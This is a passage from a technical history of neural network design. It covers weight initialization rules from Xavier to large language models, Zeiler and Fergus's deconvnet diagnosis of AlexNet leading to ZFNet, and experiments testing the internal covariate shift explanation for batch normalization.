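| He and colleagues' 19-layer network with ReLU | 6.51% | −0.59 |
| The same with PReLU | 6.28% | −0.23 |
| Three more layers | 6.27% | −0.01 |
| More filters per layer | 5.71% | −0.56 |
| Six networks combined | 4.94% | −0.77 |

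The last figure comes from the test images and the others from the validation images, so the final step is slightly uncertain.

Initialization can only have contributed to the first step, which accounts for about 27% of the total 2.16-point gain. He and colleagues believed that the gain in this step came mainly from training the whole network from scratch, without first training a shallower one. But the step also includes a different filter layout, a different pooling layer and more variation in training image size. In earlier experiments with less size variation, their design performed about as well as their own copy of VGG, which used the same pooling and starting weights.

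The He correction to the Xavier rule probably contributed very little. The networks in the table have at most 22 layers, and the Xavier rule could also train networks that deep. On the 14-layer network, the correction reduced top-5 error by 0.1 points. If initialization contributed to the first step, it was mostly because a properly scaled rule, either Xavier or He, replaced the fixed standard deviation of 0.01.

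Widening the network and combining six networks account for over 60% of the improvement, and both use more computation. The widest network needed 2.3 times as many operations as the narrower one with the same number of layers. Training took three to four weeks, on eight graphics cards for the widest network and four for the others.

### How much came from looking inside

Neither formula contains a measured number. In 2010, Glorot and Bengio knew from inspection which quantity to calculate, the shrinking gradient that Bradley had found. Someone could have done the algebra without these observations, and half of it already existed, since Yann LeCun and colleagues had recommended the forward condition in 1998. The derivation does not use the saturation curves, which take up much of the 2010 paper.

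He et al. needed inspection even less. They could see from the loss that deep networks with standard weights failed to train, and they knew that one assumption in Glorot and Bengio's derivation was false for ReLU. They looked at gradients only to confirm why the 30-layer Xavier network had stalled. The earlier measurements still had some indirect influence on the later rule, because the 2010 paper provided the derivation that He et al. corrected.

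### Measuring the scale instead of deriving it

In *All you need is a good init*, Mishkin and Matas (2015) proposed setting the starting weights by measuring the variance in each layer instead of deriving a formula for it, because every new type of layer would otherwise need its own derivation. Their method, layer-sequential unit-variance initialization (LSUV), begins with random orthonormal weight matrices, which rotate a signal without stretching it. It then sends one batch of images through the network and, starting from the lowest layer, divides each layer's weights by the standard deviation of the layer's output until the variance is close to 1. This took one to five rounds per layer. The size of the batch hardly mattered, and the whole procedure took three and a half minutes for a large network.

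Before that, they had searched for the best scale by trial. For ReLU networks, it was about 1.4 times the scale that suited a linear network, which agreed with the √2 that He and colleagues had derived.

On CIFAR-10, a thin 17-layer ReLU network reached 92.11% accuracy with LSUV, 90.91% with the He rule and 90.63% with Xavier. With tanh units, Xavier was best at 89.82%. None of the methods could train the network with sigmoid units.

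The He rule also failed with maxout units, which compute two or more weighted sums and output the largest. (Mishkin and Matas did get one such network to train, with a tiny learning rate and a lot of time.) With two sums, the larger has the same mean square as either sum alone, so there is no halving to correct. The factor of two in the He rule then doubles the variance at every layer, increasing it about 130,000 times over 17 layers. LSUV reached 93.94% with maxout because it measures the variance instead of assuming a particular unit.

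Mishkin and Matas also measured the gradients in the ReLU networks. Under the Xavier rule, the gradient's variance was about 240,000 times smaller in the first convolutional layer than in the last. It shrank by slightly more than half per layer, close to what He and colleagues' algebra implies. Under the He rule, the variances in those two layers differed by a factor of about three. These measurements clearly confirm the derivation, but the final accuracies of the two networks were only 0.28 points apart. Gradients that look alarming in a log may not do much harm, perhaps because the weight gradients can be far more even across layers than the back-propagated ones.

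The results on ImageNet were mixed. LSUV raised the accuracy of GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, from 67.2% to 68.0%. A variant of AlexNet started learning ten times sooner with LSUV, but the version with the original weights overtook it at epoch 30 and finished 1.3 points ahead. Mishkin and Matas had no explanation for this.

A variance of 1 is also not enough to make a network trainable. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out that a network set up with LSUV can still lose the differences between its inputs. Two different images may produce signals of the right size that become more alike with depth, until they are indistinguishable in the upper layers.

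Fleuret notes that PyTorch, the most widely used software for deep learning, still uses the older rule by default for standard linear layers, drawing their weights from the range ±1/√n.

### Starting weights in large language models

Language models use the transformer architecture, in which each layer adds its output to its input through a residual connection. If N layers each add an independent contribution of the same variance, the variance of the total grows in proportion to N, even when each layer on its own has the right scale. Mishkin and Matas had already seen a sign of this when they added residual connections to their 17-layer ReLU network. It no longer trained with the He rule, though it did with the smaller Xavier weights.

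In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI multiplied the starting weights of GPT-2's residual layers by 1/√N, where N is the number of those layers. This reduces the variance of each layer's contribution to 1/N of what it would otherwise be, so the total stays constant as layers are added. If each of GPT-2's 48 blocks counts as two residual layers, the factor is about 0.1. The paper describes the rule in one sentence, without measurements or a comparison.

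The developers of the open OLMo models later abandoned a related rule because of measurements on freshly initialized models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) explains that their previous model drew smaller starting weights in later layers. For a model of width 4,096, the standard deviation of the output weights fell from 0.011 in the first layer to 0.002 in the thirty-second. During training, the gradient norm and the loss jumped suddenly. The developers ran 50 documents through freshly initialized models and compared the size of the activations and gradients in the first and last layers. They summarized the result as a growth exponent, the logarithm of the ratio, divided by the number of layers, which should be near zero. An exponent of 0.05 over 32 layers would mean growth by a factor of five.

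Starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every layer gave exponents closer to zero at every width tested. The OLMo 2 team then built a test run that produced jumps quickly, mainly by shortening the period in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Extreme outliers made up 0.40% of the gradient norms with the old weights and 0.03% with the new ones. The loss no longer jumped, although it fell slightly more slowly. This is close to the 2010 procedure, and here the measurements led the team to replace a formula for the starting weights. OLMo 2 went into training with several other changes for stability, so the better behaviour of the full run is not due to the starting weights alone.

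In other settings, the choice makes little difference. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares a flat 0.02 initialization with a depth-scaled one in a 16-layer language model. Scaling cut the last layer's variance from about 3,000 to 2,000, but the loss was 2.71 with scaling and 2.70 without it.

One result goes against the idea of preserving variance in every layer. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (Hang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared the usual standard deviation of 1/√n with the smaller 1/n, where n is the number of inputs. For 2,048 inputs, these are 0.022 and 0.0005. The smaller weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 100 million parameters, but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion.

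They found two reasons for the fading gain. The first was in the formula transformers use to rescale the signal to a standard size at each layer, which divides by the signal's size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. With the smaller weights, the signal was so weak that the constant dominated and the rescaling no longer worked properly. Lowering the constant reduced the larger model's loss by 0.038. The second was that, with small weights, the model directed even more of its attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token was. A learned gate on each attention head reduced this and lowered the loss by another 0.047. Neither change helped much with weights of the usual size. With both changes, small starting weights helped about as much as making the model 79% larger, though the largest model tested had only three billion parameters.

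All of these rules describe the network before its first training step, and the variance rule no longer holds after it. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) examines this problem as layers become very wide. Its simplest example is a network that multiplies a single number x by a list of n weights U, then by a list of n weights V, and adds up the results. Under the usual rule, the entries of U have variance 1 and those of V have variance 1/n, so the output starts at a reasonable size. One step of gradient descent adds a multiple of U to V. The new output therefore includes a term proportional to the sum of the squares of U's entries, which is about n. At a width of 10,000, the output can become thousands of times too large after one step. The He rule has the same problem, since its variance also falls as 1/n.

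Maximal update parametrization fixes this by giving V a variance of 1/n² and setting a separate learning rate for each kind of layer, dividing it by n for V and multiplying it by n for U. The sum of n squares is now multiplied by 1/n, so the output changes by about the same amount at any width.

This helps developers choose the learning rate. Under the usual rule, the best learning rate for a simple image classifier shifted about tenfold as its width went from 256 to 8,192. It stayed the same under the new rule, so developers can search for it on a small model and copy it to a large one. The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size, and the search took 7% as much computation as the training run. This is perhaps the work following from the 2010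 derivation with the clearest value for large models, and it came from mathematics, not from inspecting activations.

In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek combined measurement and algebra more closely. They started from an existing design called Hyper-Connections, which replaces the single residual signal with several parallel ones, here four, and mixes them at every layer with a learned four-by-four matrix. In a model with 27 billion parameters, the loss jumped at around step 12,000 and the gradient norm became unstable. The team multiplied the mixing matrices of successive layers and calculated how much the product could amplify a signal. The amplification should have been close to 1, but it peaked at about 3,000. Small errors compound across layers, as they do with the starting weights, so a gain of 1.14 per layer grows to about 2,600 over 60 layers.

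They solved this by forcing each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each sum to 1. Such a matrix can only average the signals, and so can the product of any number of them. For example, a matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) turns signals of 3 and 1 into 2.8 and 1.2, which still total 4. The constraint applies throughout training, not only at the start. The procedure that enforces it is approximate, so the largest amplification was about 1.6 instead of exactly 1.

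The jump in the loss disappeared. Averaged over eight benchmarks, the ordinary model scored 53.1, the model with unconstrained Hyper-Connections 56.7, and the model with the constraint 57.6. Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from the extra connections, which were not a result of the measurements. The constraint added less than a point at this size, but it made the design stable enough for larger models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek adopted it for its next generation.

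## Visualizing features to retune AlexNet: the deconvolutional network and ZFNet

A network can be badly designed even when its signals are the right size in every layer. Activation statistics don't reveal such faults, so Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University used visualizations instead. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks* (2013), they argued that without a clear understanding of how these networks work, building better ones comes down to trial and error. They traced activations in AlexNet back to the pixels that caused them, found faults in its two lowest layers, and built a modified network, now known as ZFNet, that had a lower error.

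*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes the original AlexNet. The network has 60 million parameters in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, where every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The first layer applies 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels across the image at stride 4. Each graphics card had only 3 gigabytes of memory, so the team split the network across two cards. Each card held half the filters, and in layers 2, 4 and 5 a filter received only the feature maps on its own card. The team expected to get better results simply by waiting for faster cards and bigger datasets.

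### From one activation back to the pixels

Erhan and colleagues had visualized a unit by adjusting an artificial input until the unit responded as strongly as possible. A deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from a real photograph and works backwards from one activation. Zeiler had first developed deconvnets to learn features from unlabelled images, but here the deconvnet learns nothing and reuses the filters of the trained network. The procedure is:

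1. Run a photograph through the network. In every pooling window, record which position held the largest activation. These records are the switches.
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros everywhere else.
4. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
5. Apply the layer's filters in reverse, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally.
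6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

Suppose a strip of a feature map has the values 1, 3, 0, 2 in its top row and 0, 2, 5, 1 in its bottom row. Pooling over 2-by-2 blocks keeps the 3 from the left block and the 5 from the right block, and the switches record their positions as "top right" and "bottom left". If the reconstruction from the layer above then has the value 0.5 for the left block and 2 for the right, unpooling puts those values in the recorded positions and zeros elsewhere. The top row becomes 0, 0.5, 0, 0 and the bottom row becomes 0, 0, 2, 0. Without the switches, there would be 16 ways to place the two values, and the shape of the original pattern would be lost.

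To apply a reversed 3-by-3 filter, the deconvnet multiplies a single value by each of the filter's nine weights and adds the results to the nine positions below. For example, if each row of the filter is −1, 0, 1, which detects an edge between dark and light, a value of 2 adds −2, 0, 2 to each row. Where results from different values overlap, they add up.

The deconvnet's method is nearly the same as back-propagating from one activation to the pixels, as Zeiler and Fergus point out in the 2014 version of their paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. The main difference is at the ReLUs, where back-propagation blocks a signal if the unit was inactive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the backward signal itself is negative. If a unit had a forward sum of −1 and receives a backward signal of 2, back-propagation stops the signal and the deconvnet lets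 it through. With a forward sum of 3 and a backward signal of −2, back-propagation lets the signal through and the deconvnet stops it. Zeiler and Fergus also tried the back-propagation rule but found the pictures much less clear. Clear pictures can still be inaccurate, and later researchers tested how faithful the deconvnet's pictures are.

### What the pictures showed in a trained network

For each feature map, Zeiler and Fergus took the nine strongest activations across the validation images and projected each one separately down to pixels. In their own finished network, the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. The third responded to textures such as mesh and text, the fourth to more specific things such as dogs' faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in different poses. One fifth-layer map responded to nine image patches that seemed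 to have little in common, but the projections showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

To check the projections, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded what changed. When the square covered the part shown in the projection, the feature map's activity dropped sharply. Covering a Pomeranian's face but not its ball changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the lettering, but hiding a wheel harmed the classification most. The feature with the strongest activation in a layer is therefore not always the one the classification depends on. All three published examples concern the fifth layer, whereas the faults in AlexNet were in the first and second.

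The method also shows only one activation at a time. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with network inversion, which reconstructs an image from all of a layer's feature maps and so shows what information the layer has kept. Inversion would have tested the AlexNet diagnosis more directly, because that diagnosis was largely about lost information.

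Zeiler and Fergus projected the strongest activations back into pixel space at eight points between the first epoch and the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper ones took 40 to 50, so Zeiler and Fergus concluded that stopping early would have left the upper layers undertrained.

### The diagnosis of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus could view AlexNet's first-layer filters without a deconvnet. They thought the filters were a mix of very high and very low frequencies, with little in between. A high-frequency filter alternates quickly across the image, in stripes a pixel or two wide, while a low-frequency filter is more like a broad patch of colour. They also saw features they called "dead".

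They reported this as a visual judgment and gave no numbers, though they could have measured the gap, for instance by calculating each filter's frequency spectrum. Krizhevsky and colleagues had printed AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters and described a variety of frequencies and orientations, along with some coloured blobs. They did not mention any missing frequencies. They were more struck that, in every run, the filters on one card mostly ignored colour while those on the other mostly responded to it.

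The other fault was in the second layer, and seeing it required the deconvnet. The deconvnet's projections contained aliasing artifacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the first layer's stride of 4. Sampling a fine pattern at points too far apart causes aliasing, which makes the pattern look like a coarser one that isn't there. Aliasing can also make a car wheel on film seem to turn backwards.

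Suppose a first-layer filter responds to stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, its response would also rise and fall every 5 pixels. At stride 4, the network calculates the response only at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. If the response is a cosine wave, the values are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and 1. These values trace one wave 20 pixels long, so the second layer receives a pattern four times as coarse as the real one.

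To avoid this, the samples must be less than half a cycle apart. A stride of 4 can therefore only represent patterns that repeat over more than 8 pixels, and a stride of 2 those that repeat over more than 4. An 11-pixel filter can easily learn finer patterns than a stride of 4 can represent, as AlexNet's high-frequency filters did, so the diagnosis also makes sense in theory. Some of the artifacts may have come from the deconvnet, though, since reversing a stride-4 layer places copies of the filter four pixels apart.

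### The changes

Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 pixels to 7 by 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The first layer then produced grids of 110 by 110 activations instead of 55 by 55, four times as many. They found that the first-layer filters were now more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the second-layer pictures were free of aliasing.

They also changed the stride of the second layer from 1 to 2, which they mention only when describing the final network. According to *Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), which tested a similar network, this keeps the computing time reasonable. Both AlexNet and ZFNet shrink the image by a factor of 16 before the third layer, including pooling, but ZFNet does so more gradually, in steps of 2, 2, 2 and 2 rather than 4, 2, 1 and 2. The third, fourth and fifth layers work on 13-by-13 grids in both networks.

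When Zeiler and Fergus displayed the first-layer filters during training, they also saw a few filters grow to dominate the rest. To stop this, they calculated the root mean square of each filter's weights (the square root of the average squared weight) after updates. Whenever it exceeded 0.1, they scaled the filter down to bring this value back to 0.1. A filter at 0.25, for example, has all its weights multiplied by 0.4. They called this step crucial, especially in the first layer, where pixel values run from about −128 to 128 and can produce very large weight updates. QK-Clip, used much later to limit attention logits in Kimi K2, also scales weights down when a measured value exceeds a threshold.

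The rescaling is a good example of a fix that came from inspecting the network, perhaps a clearer one than the change of stride. One filter is visibly far stronger than the others, and rescaling acts directly on that imbalance. But Zeiler and Fergus published only a picture of the filters without rescaling, and no error rate, so the effect of rescaling on accuracy is unknown.

### The results

They first trained their own copy of AlexNet, to make sure that any improvement would not come from their software or training procedure. The copy came within 0.1 points of the published error. Their main results on ImageNet were:

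| Network | Top-1 error, validation | Top-5 error, validation | Top-5 error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as published | 40.7% | 18.2% | |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% | |
| ZFNet | 38.4% | 16.5% | |
| ZFNet with wider layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| Five AlexNets combined | 38.1% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Five ZFNets combined | 36.7% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| Five ZFNets and the wider one combined | 36.0% | 14.7% | 14.8% |

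ZFNet's top-5 error was 1.6 points lower than the AlexNet copy's, a difference of about 800 of the 50,000 validation images. That is far more than chance in the choice of validation images could explain. Zeiler and Fergus did not report how much the error varies between runs with different random starting weights, but a single ZFNet did almost as well as five AlexNets combined.

The best error rate, 14.8%, came from combining six networks. Five were ZFNets, which together reached 15.3% using only the ordinary training set. This matched the original AlexNet team's best result, which used seven networks, two of them also trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. The last half point came from adding a sixth network with more feature maps, a change unrelated to the visualizations. The result was still well behind the winner of the 2013 competition.

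The training errors support the redesign. Top-1 error fell from 35.1% to 33.1% on the training images and from 40.5% to 38.4% on the validation images, so ZFNet fitted its training data slightly better and the whole improvement carried over to new images. Widening layers 3 to 5 lowered training error by another 14.3 points, to 18.8%, but validation error by only 0.9 points, so most of what the extra maps learned was specific to the training images.

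The redesign mattered less when Zeiler and Fergus reused the network on other datasets. They kept its first seven layers fixed and trained only a new output layer. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, accuracy rose to 74.2%, from a previous best of 55.2%. The same network trained from scratch on Caltech-256 reached only 38.8%, so the improvement depended on training on ImageNet first. On the smaller Caltech-101, their network reached 86.5%, compared with 86.1% for DeCAF, an earlier network closely modelled on AlexNet. Almost all of the gain on these datasets came from the amount of ImageNet training data, and an unmodified AlexNet would have achieved most of it.

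### Other differences between the two networks

*A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives the usual account, that the visualizations revealed inactive neurons and aliasing and that these findings led to the redesign. But ZFNet differs from AlexNet in more than filter size and stride, and no published run changes only those two settings.

ZFNet also differs from AlexNet in how its layers are connected. Zeiler and Fergus trained on a single GPU, so they did not need AlexNet's split and connected every filter to all the maps in the layer below. This roughly doubles the number of weights in each layer that used to be split, which could have lowered the error even without the changes guided by the visualizations.

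Replacing AlexNet's split connections with full ones probably didn't improve ZFNet. In *Deep Roots*, Ioannou, Robertson and colleagues (2016) compared AlexNet with and without the split and found that the split version's top-5 error was about one point lower, even though it had fewer weights. They suggest that limiting the connections discourages overfitting. If the same holds for Zeiler and Fergus's training procedure, the full connections made ZFNet slightly worse, and the other changes had to make up for it.

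The full connections do account for nearly all of the extra computation. The cost of a convolutional layer is the number of positions in its grid, times the number of filters, times the number of weights in each filter. AlexNet's first layer has 55 × 55 positions, 96 filters and 11 × 11 × 3 weights per filter, which makes 105 million multiply-adds (one multiplication and one addition) per image. ZFNet's has 110 × 110 positions, 96 filters and 7 × 7 × 3 weights, which makes 171 million. The same calculation for every layer, in millions of multiply-adds, gives:

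| Layer | AlexNet | AlexNet with full connections | ZFNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 105 | 171 |
| 2 | 224 | 448 | 415 |
| 3 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 4 | 112 | 224 | 224 |
| 5 | 75 | 150 | 150 |
| Fully connected layers | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Total | 724 | 1,135 | 1,168 |

The total for AlexNet matches the 724 million in *Hardware for Machine Learning* (2016). ZFNet uses 61% more computation than AlexNet, but only 3% more than an AlexNet with full connections. In the first layer, the smaller filters offset much of the extra computation from the finer grid. The larger stride slightly reduces the computation in the second layer.

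It is unclear whether ZFNet's second layer kept AlexNet's split connections. Zeiler and Fergus write that they replaced the split connections in layers 3, 4 and 5, but AlexNet's split layers were 2, 4 and 5. If they left the second layer split, ZFNet's total is 960 million, a third more than AlexNet's. Either way, the extra computation is a weak explanation for the lower error, because most of it went into connections that seem not to have helped.

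The remaining changes are the new filter size, the new strides and the rescaling of dominant filters. Inspecting the network prompted all of them except the new second-layer stride, which saved computation. The published results don't show how much each change contributed. Most of the improvement might have come from the smaller filters, the smaller stride, or the rescaling if the copy of AlexNet was trained without it, which the paper leaves unclear.

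### A wider network with the old first layer

Zeiler's doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2014), and an early version of the 2013 paper both present a different network as the best one. This network kept AlexNet's 11-by-11 filters and stride of 4. Its improvement came from more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 (512, 1,024 and 512 instead of 384, 384 and 256). Its top-5 error was 16.4%.

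So a network with both of the faults that Zeiler and Fergus later diagnosed did as well as the one that cured them. The 2014 paper doesn't mention it. Together, the two accounts provide four networks to compare, here with their top-5 validation errors and multiply-adds per image:

| First layer | Usual width in layers 3 to 5 | Wider layers 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 11-by-11 filters, stride 4 | 18.1% (0.72 billion) | 16.4% (2.44 billion) |
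| 7-by-7 filters, stride 2 | 16.5% (1.17 billion) | 16.0% (2.48 billion) |

The right-hand column is the closest available test of the change the pictures inspired. Both wide networks have full connections and need almost the same amount of computation. The new first layer lowered the top-5 error by 0.4 points and the top-1 error by 0.8, much less than the 1.6 and 2.1 points in the narrower networks. The comparison is still imperfect, because the second layer's stride also changed and the thesis doesn't mention any rescaling of filters.

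The training times suggest that the two improved networks do differ as described, even though their errors are very close and combining five networks gave 15.3% in both cases. Zeiler reports 24 days for 70 epochs on one graphics card, and the 2014 paper reports 12 days for the same number of epochs on the same model of card. The wide network requires 2.1 times as many multiply-adds, which is close to the twofold difference in training time.

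On these figures, redesigning the lower layers reduced the error about as much as doubling the computation. That is an advantage for a university laboratory that trains on single cards, though a new generation of hardware brings a similar one. Combining the two changes reduced the error by less than the sum of their separate effects. Widening lowered it by 1.7 points with the old first layer (including any effect of the full connections), but by only 0.5 with the new one.

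Zeiler had arrived at the wider network in a more ordinary way, by resizing or removing layers and retraining each time. The 2014 paper includes similar experiments. Removing one fully connected layer from the copy of AlexNet raised the top-5 error from 18.1% to 18.4%, although that layer has about 17 million weights. Removing both of the large fully connected layers raised the error to 22.4%, and removing the third and fourth convolutional layers raised it to 22.1%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the overall depth matters more than any particular layer.

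Doubling the size of ZFNet's fully connected layers raised the top-5 error on new images from 16.5% to 17.0%, and halving it raised the error to 17.6%. Enlarging both these layers and layers 3 to 5 reduced the training error to 10.0% but raised the top-5 error on new images to 16.9%. Nobody could have predicted these results from pictures of the filters. The introductions to the thesis and the 2014 paper still credit the visualization tools with leading to better architectures, even though the best network in the thesis came from adding feature maps.

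### One case and an unknown number of attempts

Like a medical case report, the ZFNet paper shows from a single case that something is possible: inspecting a network's features can lead to a better network. Zeiler and Fergus examined the features of AlexNet, the best image classifier of the previous year, and found a specific fault. They made a simple change to address it and ended up with a clearly better network. The change made the first-layer filters smaller, which would not have been an obvious thing to try if the aim were only to add capacity.

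A case report can't show how often this works. Zeiler and Fergus write that they explored different architectures, but they don't say how many they tried or how many of those came from the visualizations. If only one of five ideas they tested worked, visualization looks much less efficient than if their first idea worked. Researchers who inspect a network and find nothing useful rarely publish that, so even a collection of published cases would overstate the success rate.

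The result also doesn't establish that the diagnosis was correct. A finer grid in the first layer keeps four times as many activations, which might help for reasons unrelated to aliasing or missing frequencies. One test would be to train networks at several strides, measure the aliasing in each, and check whether the error rises with it. Another would be to blur the first layer's output before sampling, which removes the aliasing without changing the stride and should also improve the network if the diagnosis is right.

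The gain is similar in size to what the AlexNet team had achieved through ordinary design work. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that they cut the top-5 error by 1.2 points by adding a layer that damps strong responses when neighbouring maps are also active. Letting the pooling windows overlap cut it by another 0.3. They had borrowed the damping idea from biology, adapted earlier pooling methods, and kept the changes that lowered the error.

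A search could have found the new first layer without any visualizations. Strides from 1 to 4 and odd filter widths from 3 to 11 make 20 combinations. Training each one for 12 days would have taken a single graphics card about eight months, or somewhat longer because a stride of 1 requires more computation. Shorter training runs could have ruled out the worst candidates sooner. A company with 20 cards could have tested most of the combinations in two weeks without knowing anything about aliasing, but looking at the filters first would have saved a laboratory with one or two cards a great deal of time.

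## Tests of whether the diagnoses were right

A change can improve a network even if the reason given for it is wrong. The best-documented example is batch normalization, a layer that standardizes the signals inside a network during training. In *Batch Normalization* (2015), Ioffe and Szegedy justified it with a diagnosis of what slows training, and within a few years most deep networks used it. Other researchers later tested the diagnosis by putting the supposed fault back into a normalized network, which trained almost as well as before.

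### The case for internal covariate shift

The distribution of a layer's inputs changes during training because the weights of the layers below it change at every step. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training because every layer has to keep readjusting. With sigmoid units, the shift can also push a unit's summed input onto the flat parts of the curve, causing the saturation that Glorot and Bengio had seen.

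Their remedy is a layer that works on one batch at a time, where a batch is the small group of training examples that the network processes in a single step. For each unit, the layer takes the weighted sums for all the examples in the batch, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies the results by a number γ and adds a number β, both of which the network learns. If a unit's sums for four images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Setting γ to 2.24 and β to 5 would restore the original sums, so the layer doesn't limit what the network can compute. After training, the layer uses fixed averages from the training data, so the prediction for one image no longer depends on the others in its batch.

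Gradient descent has to take the normalization into account. In early experiments, Ioffe and Szegedy computed the means and variances outside the gradient step, and the model diverged. If a step raises a unit's bias to lower the loss, subtracting the mean cancels the change. The loss stays the same, so the next step raises the bias again, and the bias grows indefinitely. Batch normalization avoids this by back-propagating through the mean and standard deviation too.

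To get direct evidence that drifting layer inputs slow training, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) trained two small MNIST networks, one with batch normalization and one without. Each had three hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. Over 50,000 steps, they tracked the inputs to one typical unit in the last hidden layer of each network. The inputs drifted in the ordinary network and were much steadier in the normalized one, which also had higher test accuracy. This is weak evidence for the diagnosis, because normalization resets the mean and variance at every step and would steady the inputs whether or not drift was what slowed training.

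The practical results were much stronger. Inception, a variant of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, needed 31 million steps to reach 72.2% accuracy. Batch normalization alone cut this to 13.3 million. Also raising the learning rate fivefold and making a few other changes, such as weakening weight decay, cut it to 2.1 million. At 30 times the original learning rate, the normalized network eventually reached 74.8%. Without normalization, even the fivefold increase made the weights overflow.

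A batch-normalized Inception network with sigmoid units reached 69.8% accuracy, while the same network without normalization never did better than chance. This fits the 2010 finding that saturation hinders sigmoid networks. It doesn't show whether the sigmoid's nonzero mean or its shallow slope caused the problem, because batch normalization compensates for both. It subtracts whatever the nonzero mean adds to the next layer's sums and rescales a signal that the shallow slope has shrunk.

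### Putting the shift back

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, trained a VGG-style network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalization. The normalized network trained faster and reached 83% test accuracy, compared with 80% for the ordinary one. But when they plotted the inputs to a layer during training, the inputs looked almost equally stable in both networks.

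They then trained a third network, adding random noise to every activation right after normalization. The noise had a nonzero mean and a variance other than 1, and both changed at every step, so each unit's output distribution kept changing. If batch normalization worked by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have removed its benefit. Instead, the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalized one and much better than the ordinary one, even though its inputs were less stable than the ordinary network's. The same amount of noise stopped the ordinary network from training at all.

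The experiment is imperfect because the next normalization layer undoes part of the disturbance. If the noise shifts a whole batch in the same direction, subtracting the batch mean removes much of that shift. This may be why the normalized network tolerated noise that the ordinary one could not. But the weights between the two normalization layers still received shifting inputs, which Ioffe and Szegedy blamed for slow training.

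Santurkar and colleagues also considered whether the mean and variance were the wrong things to measure. The important quantity for training is how much a layer's gradient changes when the layers below it are updated. They therefore computed each layer's gradient twice on the same batch, before and after updating all the layers below, and defined internal covariate shift as the size of the difference.

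For example, suppose a network has two weights, its output is w₁ · w₂, the target is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2, and the gradients are 2 for w₁ and 1 for w₂. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w₁ to 0.8. With w₂ still at 2, the gradient for w₂ is now 0.48. The shift is 0.52, so about half of the planned change to w₂ was a response to the old value of w₁.

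By this measure, the normalized networks had as much internal covariate shift as the ordinary ones, and often more. The difference was largest in a 25-layer network with no activation functions. The ordinary version had almost no shift throughout training, while the normalized version had nearly uncorrelated gradients before and after the update but learned far better. Larger steps also produce larger shifts, so some of the increase may only reflect the size of the normalized networks' steps. Even so, batch normalization is unlikely to work by reducing internal covariate shift, since it often increases it.

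They also tried dividing by other measures of size, such as the average or largest absolute value, instead of the standard deviation. These variants trained about as well as batch normalization, although their layer inputs shifted more than those of a network without normalization.

### The smoother loss surface

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss a smoother function of the weights, rather than by reducing covariate shift. A gradient gives the slope only at the current weights. If the slope changes abruptly nearby, a large step can increase the loss, so the learning rate has to stay small. They measured smoothness at various points in training by moving different distances along the gradient and recording how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed almost a hundred times less in the normalized network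 than in the unnormalized one.

They also proved a bound for a single normalization layer. Let g be the list of gradients for one unit's sums over a batch of m examples in the ordinary network, and ŷ the normalized sums. In the normalized network, the squared length of the gradient is at most

(γ²/σ²) · (‖g‖² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢŷᵢ)²/m),

where σ is the standard deviation of the unit's sums. The two subtracted terms correspond to changes that normalization would cancel anyway. Raising all the sums in a batch equally has no effect, because the layer subtracts the mean, and stretching them has no effect because it divides by the standard deviation. For a batch of four with g = (3, 1, 1, −1) and ŷ = (1, 1, −1, −1), the squared length of g is 12. Each of the two terms removes 4, so with γ = σ only 4 remains. If σ is smaller than γ, the factor in front can cancel this gain, but Santurkar and colleagues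 found that σ tends to be large in practice.

Later theory partly supports the diagnoses. In *Mean-field Analysis of Batch Normalization*, Wei, Stokes and Schwab (2019) calculated that batch normalization flattens the loss surface of deep networks, and used this result to predict the largest learning rate at which training converges. Their experiments agreed with the prediction.

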